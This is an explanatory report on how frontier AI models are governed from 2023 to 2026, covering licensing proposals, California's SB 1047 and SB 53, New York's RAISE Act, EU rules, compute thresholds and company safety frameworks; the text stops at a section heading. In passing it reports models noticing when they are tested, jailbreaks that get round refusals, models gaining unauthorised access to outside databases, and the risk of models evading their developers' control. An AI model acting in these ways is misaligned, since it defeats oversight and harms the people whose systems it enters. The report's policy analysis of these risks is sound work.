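# Governing the most capable AI models: what policy has settled on since 2023 and what is still disputed

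## Frontier models and how policy on them changed after 2023

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, government orders and company commitments that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all of it dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It concerns a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It addresses a few severe harms, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models acting outside human control. Copyright, biased hiring software and the effect of AI on jobs mostly fall under other rules.

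### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change as new ones are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer, as distinct from the firms that build products on it and the people who use those products.

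Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text, code and images through a network and adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the network's predictions. Once training ends, the weights are effectively the model, because anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it, copy it or train it further. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

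Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Even specialist writing confuses this total with a speed. A data centre running at 10²⁰ operations per second would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas the model's abilities only show up afterwards.

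An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or compare its answers on laboratory problems with those of specialists. Bommasani and colleagues cite a result in which o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Success shows that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or supplied the right tools, and a user may do better a month after release. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect that someone is testing them, and they call current methods "nascent and ad hoc". An evaluation therefore shows the least a model can do, but much of the policy described below treats the result as the most it can do.

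### Why some rules attach to the model itself

Most rules for software govern how it is used. A bank is responsible for its credit-scoring system and a hospital for its diagnostic tools, whatever model they run on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made what has become the standard argument that this approach leaves a gap. Its contributors included academics and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim.

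The group argues that developers train models for general skill, and that particular skills sometimes appear abruptly and unintentionally, though it notes that researchers dispute how abrupt these jumps are. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability. After release, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals. Capable models also spread. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost very little, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

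Rules for banks and hospitals don't apply to a criminal who downloads a model's weights. The developer is the last party a government can find and hold to a rule, and the government has to do so before the model is released. Arguably it has to act even earlier, because a thief can steal weights from a company that has released nothing.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that rules on the model have a weakness, because harm often depends on context that no developer can see. The same writing skill can produce a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a knife, whose safety on a playground is a different question from its safety in general. Rules on the model make most sense for abilities that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as designing a pathogen, and less sense the more the harm depends on who is using the model and where.

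### 2023: licences, promises and a duty to report

The early proposals were ambitious. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Altman (2023) was slightly more guarded in his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. The "or" matters because a government could refuse a model under licensing, while under registration it would only know that the model exists.

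Two months later Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- a standing process, with outside experts, for writing and revising safety standards;
- visibility for regulators, through registration, mandatory reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- some means of making developers comply, from voluntary certification through fines to licences.

They distinguished a licence to deploy a model, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one. They found fewer precedents for development licences, one being the special certificates for experimental aircraft. They considered this more intrusive licence because companies use models internally and test them on small groups well before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

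On a fair reading, the paper made only a conditional case for licensing, though people often remember it as an outright call for it. The group thought licences were warranted only for the riskiest activities, given evidence of possible large-scale harm and the failure of milder tools. They said that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified, and warned that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology and entrench the largest firms. They were firmer that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

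Self-regulation came first. In July 2023 seven companies accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included security testing before release, partly by independent experts. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they meant only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Those commitments therefore did not cover products already on sale.

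President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) went further. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, "dual-use foundation models", roughly the frontier models of this account. Companies had to report their training plans, how they secured the training, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies did not need the government's permission, so in the terms of the July paper the order provided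 visibility without licensing. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no duties, but the meeting had other, more lasting effects. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test models (now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and the participating governments backed an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. California's advisers later took their central idea from that report.

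### 2024: California tries to legislate

At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made another set of promises, this time to write and publish safety frameworks. The attempt at binding law came from the California Legislature, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047.

The bill would have required developers to have a written safety and security protocol, and the ability to shut the model down completely, before training a covered model. The state attorney general would have received each developer's safety plan and could have taken action against a developer whose own models did harm or put the public in imminent danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the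 maximum civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations, or $10 million and then $30 million for a training run that used $100 million of computing. The bill also covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies).

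Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought SB 1047. OpenAI's opposition was awkward because its chief executive had asked for licences sixteen months earlier and the bill did not even require them, although the company's stated position was that such rules should be federal. Opponents were especially hostile to the bill's liability provisions and shutdown duty. Representative Nancy Pelosi criticised the bill, saying it might harm innovation and the American AI industry, while Elon Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

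The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and he feared that it would hold back innovation.

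These reasons support different conclusions. If small models are equally dangerous, the natural remedy is a law that covers more of them, which the bill's opponents would not have welcomed. Anderljung and colleagues had also already addressed the point about specialised models. They deliberately excluded such models from their definition because someone who builds a system to find toxic molecules knows what it is for, and ordinary law can deal with that person more easily.

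Newsom's stronger objection was that SB 1047 ignored the context in which a model is used. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on the users of an unsafe system or on the system itself. That reply seems right for pathogens and cyberattacks. It is much less convincing for harms such as a biased parole decision, but SB 1047 was not aimed at those.

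### 2025: disclosure, and the dilemma behind it

When Newsom issued the veto, he also asked for expert advice. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out on 17 June 2025. Its co-leads were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They took no position on any particular bill.

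Bommasani and colleagues built their work around what Bengio's international report calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for firm evidence, it may be unprepared or no longer able to prevent the harm, particularly if the models' abilities jump. Governments usually respond to this kind of dilemma by studying the problem for a few years. That works badly for frontier models because the technology changes faster than the studies appear and the companies hold most of the relevant facts.

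They proposed requiring companies to produce the evidence. Developers would publish how they test and secure their models, whistleblowers and outside researchers would have legal protection, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms as they occurred. This "trust but verify" approach lets developers, who know most, choose their own safety practices, but has someone independent check their claims. Its appeal is that a disclosure rule gives the state the facts it needs for stricter rules if the risks prove large, and imposes only some paperwork if they prove small.

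Bommasani and colleagues supported the "verify" half with the history of tobacco and oil companies, which held internal evidence of harm that the public did not see for years. They said they were not attributing the same motives to AI developers. They also rejected the view that only harm already observed counts as evidence, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. But they asked policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what a search engine already offers.

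They thought the evidence had shifted since the veto. In May 2025, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed to keep the model from helping people with only basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The approach soon became law in California and New York. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

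Disclosure requirements survived the legislative process better than requirements for outside verification. According to CSIS, California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Two other California bills from 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with the outside bodies that could do this checking. A disclosure law with weak checking still produces evidence, but the tobacco example shows the risk of relying on evidence that is mostly what developers choose to provide.

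### 2026: real systems, and the return of mandatory checks

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its model Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The Trump administration had spent a year opposing state AI laws, but according to CSIS, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett now said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would closely resemble the licensing idea of 2023.

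The final order was much milder. Early drafts had the government receiving models 90 days in advance, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Even this is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Under another clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Unlike the 2023 order, this one does not use training compute to define which models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Ten days after the signing, the administration did resort to compulsion. CSIS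 reports that an export-control directive of 12 June blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

By the autumn, risks once called hypothetical had been documented, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The Carnegie group expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. It still defends SB 53 as a first step, and wants California to become better able to check developers' claims.

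The argument that regulators should wait for evidence has become weaker for cyber risks, because the evidence now consists of intrusions into real systems. The argument remains stronger for biological weapons, where the case for concern still rests mainly on evaluations and inference.

Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside audits that California and New York had left optional. The federal government still preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord provides for outside auditors but is not enforceable in court.

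| Instrument | Date and status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024; voluntary | Companies promise to publish and follow safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act of 13 June 2024, in force since 1 August 2024; Code published 10 July 2025 | Sets binding duties for general-purpose models; the voluntary Code is one way to show compliance |
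| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Similar duties, plus compulsory outside audits |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026; participation voluntary | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber abilities |
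| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Six companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

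## Which models and companies the rules cover

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same test to decide whether their laws apply to a company that trains a large model, while the European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had estimates in May 2026 for three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two. On those figures, the strictest European duties applied to about six times as many models.

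### The tests in law and in the main proposals

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Revenue from any line of business counts, so a small frontier developer inside a large corporate group is classified as large.

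Under SB 53, the revenue test determines which duties apply. Only large developers must write and publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. CSIS therefore defines the law's scope slightly too narrowly when it says SB 53 covers only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

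New York reached the same numbers after its legislature amended the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul had signed the bill while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found two remaining differences of scope: New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research. The geographical limit probably excludes very little because, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*,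 any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois comes under those states' laws.

Illinois legislators copied California's definitions almost word for word into SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the final law includes the 10²⁶ threshold.

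The EU AI Act sets two thresholds for training compute and has no revenue test. CSIS notes that basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10²³ operations, and heavier duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, begin at 10²⁵. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", though the developer may try to show otherwise. The European AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

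Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 rely more on the size of the company. Anthropic (2026), a framework written mainly for the US federal government, would adopt the European compute threshold and add a company test: more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The spending criterion would bring in a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing yet, which is not subject to the heavier duties in California.

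The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would fall outside the "large" tier. LegiScan lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and pending in committee.

| Rule | Model test | Company test | Who can change the line |
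|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million gross revenue, for the heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | Same, with a link to New York | Same | Legislature; a regulator can write implementing rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | None | European Commission |
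| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Yearly review by a government agency |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion | Commerce Department, upwards only |

### Estimating a model's training compute

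Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers that they choose in advance: the number of parameters (the weights of the network) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. This gives the usual rule:

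training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only part of the network for each token, in which case only the active parameters count. Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

That is nearly ten times the EU line and 4 percent below the American one. The developer might then improve the model with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and software rewards good attempts. If this takes 5 percent of the original compute, the total rises to 1.008 × 10²⁶.

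The extra 5 percent counts. SB 53's definition includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Illinois text uses the same words, Gluck reads New York's law the same way, and the EU also counts cumulative compute. The American laws therefore cover the improved model, even though they didn't cover the original. If the developer planned the extra training from the start, SB 53 probably already applied then, because its definition of a frontier developer includes the compute a person "intends to use".

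The rule of thumb is too rough for a case this close. It leaves out some of the network's operations, especially when the model processes long documents, and the omission can easily exceed 4 percent. A developer this near the threshold would need a count from its own hardware records.

### The case for compute thresholds

Lawmakers chose compute because developers can measure it before release, it tracks what a model can do, and small firms can't afford large amounts of it. If all three reasons hold, lawmakers can use a single compute threshold to identify potentially dangerous models early without regulating everyone else. All three reasons have weakened since 2023, though not equally.

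The strongest part of the case for compute thresholds is that developers can measure training compute before they release a model. This is much harder for anyone else. The three models Epoch listed above 10²⁶ operations were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to CSIS. The list included nothing from Anthropic or Google, although both had released more capable models by May 2026. Either those companies used less compute or, more likely, they hadn't published enough for anyone to tell.

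SB 53 doesn't fix this, because developers can leave the compute total out of their transparency reports. A company that wrongly decides it is below the compute threshold would publish nothing, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

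More training compute generally produces a more capable model when developers use similar methods, but methods differ and improve. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) objected that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in lighter rules, but later events have supported the objection.

One difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's skill using a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts the compute used for the student's own training and later modifications, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. New York's legislators dropped the clause, and CSIS suggests they saw that it would miss small, powerful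 models made in other ways.

The model behind that clause was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics and coding tests. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but DeepSeek says it made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3, and then distilled R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations under the formula. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1's later training would have had to triple the total to reach the EU threshold. The AI Office's power of designation exists for models like R1, and California has no equivalent.

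More efficient training has the same effect more gradually. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses one suggested remedy, "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better methods. But regulators would then need an agreed measure of how much the methods have improved, and the original number was appealing because it required no such measure.

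Developers also now spend compute differently. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* notes that some kinds of training add more capability per operation than others, and that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, probably adds more at present. In the worked example, the last 5 percent of compute might well matter more than the 5 percent before it.

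The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations spares small firms for now, but the European threshold of 10²⁵ is within reach of a well-funded start-up. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ costs $14 million. A start-up that crossed the European threshold would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies", as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put it in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024).

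The protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, many of which will be far from the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that have become ordinary while missing small ones that have become dangerous. The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the department could exempt the ordinary large models but couldn't bring in the dangerous small ones.

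Compute still works as a first filter if someone can add the models it misses. The EU can do this. California's legislators considered a weaker power, under which the attorney general would have reported to them on dangerous smaller developers, but covering those developers would have required new legislation. They dropped the proposal. The findings at the start of SB 53 acknowledge only that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 could create a "false sense of security", and this objection applies about as well to SB 53, which he signed.

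### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed deciding which developers a law covers by looking at features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, rather than features of its models. The law would then regulate the company's conduct as a whole. Governments already regulate banks and insurers this way.

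The proposal has practical advantages. Auditors know how to check spending, and a company can't avoid the rule by splitting its compute among several models or moving it from early training to later stages. A company-wide duty also suits risks that aren't tied to any single model, such as thieves stealing research secrets or staff using an unfinished system for months before anyone decides whether to release it. A spending threshold protects small firms directly, whereas a compute threshold does so only through the price of chips.

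An obvious objection to a spending threshold is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. If methods keep improving as fast as they have so far, a firm spending well under any plausible threshold could reproduce an ability that cost a leading laboratory billions a year or two earlier. The usual reply is that the largest spenders will normally reach a new danger first, so supervising them gives everyone else some warning. That seems right, but the warning does little to contain the danger because it doesn't give a government any authority over a small firm that later develops the same ability.

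Another difficulty is that a company can move research to a partner or a subsidiary, so the law needs a broad definition of affiliates, as SB 53 has. A foreign company might not share its financial records. And a large company may spend billions on AI that poses no catastrophic risk, such as video recommendation systems, which is a good reason to keep some test of the model as well.

The laws already combine tests of the model and the company. SB 53 covers companies that train a model above its compute threshold, and a company's revenue then determines how much it has to do. Anthropic's proposal gives more weight to the company by counting research spending. Anthropic also concedes that dangerous models may one day need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Executive Order 14409 already uses one, but only for cyber capabilities. But nobody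 can apply such a threshold until the model exists, and an evaluation that missed dangerous capabilities would leave the model outside the rules.

The rules work best when they combine a company test for the leading developers with a power to designate individual models from other developers, but no American law has both.

### Which risks count, and how large they must be

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

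- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. The present wording is easier to satisfy than that of an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and, Gluck notes, also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

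The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helps with 10,000 small frauds doesn't qualify, whatever the total loss. The phrase "foreseeable and material" has no set probability, so each developer has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance counts.

The cyber clause is even odder because, on a plain reading, it excludes attacks carried out under human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to write ransomware, directed every step itself and caused $2 billion in damage to hospitals, the clause would not cover the attack. The *FRONTIER Act* would close this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list in the weapons clause. It would also replace "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, so the test would be what the model adds rather than how skilled it is.

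European law covers more kinds of risk than the American laws do. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Its Code of Practice covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the American laws do, but also covers other risks, among which CSIS lists large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Under EU rules, but not California's, a developer selling in both markets would have to study whether its model could manipulate voters on a large scale.

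The broader list covers real harms, but they are harder to test for. Evaluators can at least test whether a model helps with a pathogen, but people disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Anthropic would focus more narrowly on biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Unlike the state laws, its list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons and includes automated research.

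### Open-weight models

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The AI Act excuses many open-source models from its documentation duties, but not models that pose systemic risk. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, publishing the weights of an existing model could count as a substantial modification because it may call for a new risk assessment.

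The same tests formally apply to open-weight models, but each fits them less well. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Large groups such as Meta and Alibaba exceed the $500 million revenue threshold through their other business, but an independent laboratory may never reach it, in which case California would never require it to have a safety framework. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, some of which have no office or assets in any American state.

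The compute test also has a gap when one company trains a model and another modifies it. Suppose a developer publishes the 9.6 × 10²⁵ model from the worked example, and another company downloads it and adds the 5 percent of reinforcement learning. The combined training exceeds 10²⁶. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person itself "has used, or intends to use", and the second company has used only about 5 × 10²⁴, so neither company crosses the threshold. The Illinois wording is less explicit, and a court might read it differently.

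How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that, since 2023, open-weight models had matched closed ones on its general capability index after about three months on average. A 2024 Epoch study compared individual benchmarks and found lags of five to 22 months. General scores may overstate the abilities of open models, since some are trained on closed models' answers and do best on familiar kinds of test. Even a 22-month lag is shorter than the time better methods take to cut the compute needed for the same abilities tenfold. Open-weight developers who catch up that quickly will often still need training runs near the thresholds, so the compute test can cover them. The models that fall outside it will mostly come later, when the same abilities take less compute to train.

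## Safety frameworks

Under all three state laws, a large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Legislators left nearly all of the content to the companies.

### How a framework works

A framework consists of if-then promises that a company makes before it knows what its next model can do. If the model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Most frameworks go through the same six steps. For biological weapons they might look like this:

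1. Name a severe risk: a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. Describe how the harm would come about (the "threat model"): a person with an undergraduate science degree uses the model to correct laboratory mistakes that would otherwise have stopped them.
3. Set a capability threshold: the model gives such a person significant help.
4. Test for it: compare how well people plan with the model and without it, and have specialists probe its answers.
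5. Apply the safeguards due at that level: filters that block dangerous answers, and better protection against theft of the weights.
6. Decide whether to proceed: release the model, restrict it, or hold it back until the safeguards work.

The tests and security a model needs depend largely on the threat model. If the concern is novices, testers check whether the model can give them step-by-step help. Expert teams need ideas they don't already have, so testing for that threat has to be different. Security probably also has to be stronger, because such a team may be able to steal the weights. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 covers many biological tests, including virology problems, trials of how much the model helped people acquire a bioweapon, and attempts to evade DNA suppliers' screening.

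Unlike a statement of principles, a safety framework makes commitments specific enough for outsiders to tell when a company has broken them. One example is a promise to add filters once a model passes a given threshold. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for any test result to show that a company has broken it.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write them. Unlike a framework, which covers models that don't exist yet, a safety case has to reach a conclusion about a specific one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely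 to have strong covert capabilities. A critic who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about models at those levels. It had also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that lawmakers would draw on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

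The policy also restricted training. Under the original text, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Companies introduced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and CSIS counts 20 signatories. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't stay below the thresholds, but nobody had the power to enforce these commitments.

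California made the framework a legal duty but left out the promise to hold a model back. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches a list of topics, including:

- setting thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards in light of the results, and reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
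- protecting unreleased weights;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round its overseers.

The statute itself doesn't set any thresholds or safeguards. The company must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty.

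New York's requirements are very similar to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the bill the legislature passed would also have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's amendments removed that ban.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice is more demanding. A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The Code keeps the Seoul promise in that a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the company still writes the criteria for what is acceptable.

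The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign the Code, so a company that weakens its framework still has that duty. In California, by contrast, a company's duty to apply particular safeguards comes mostly from its own framework.

### What nine texts have in common

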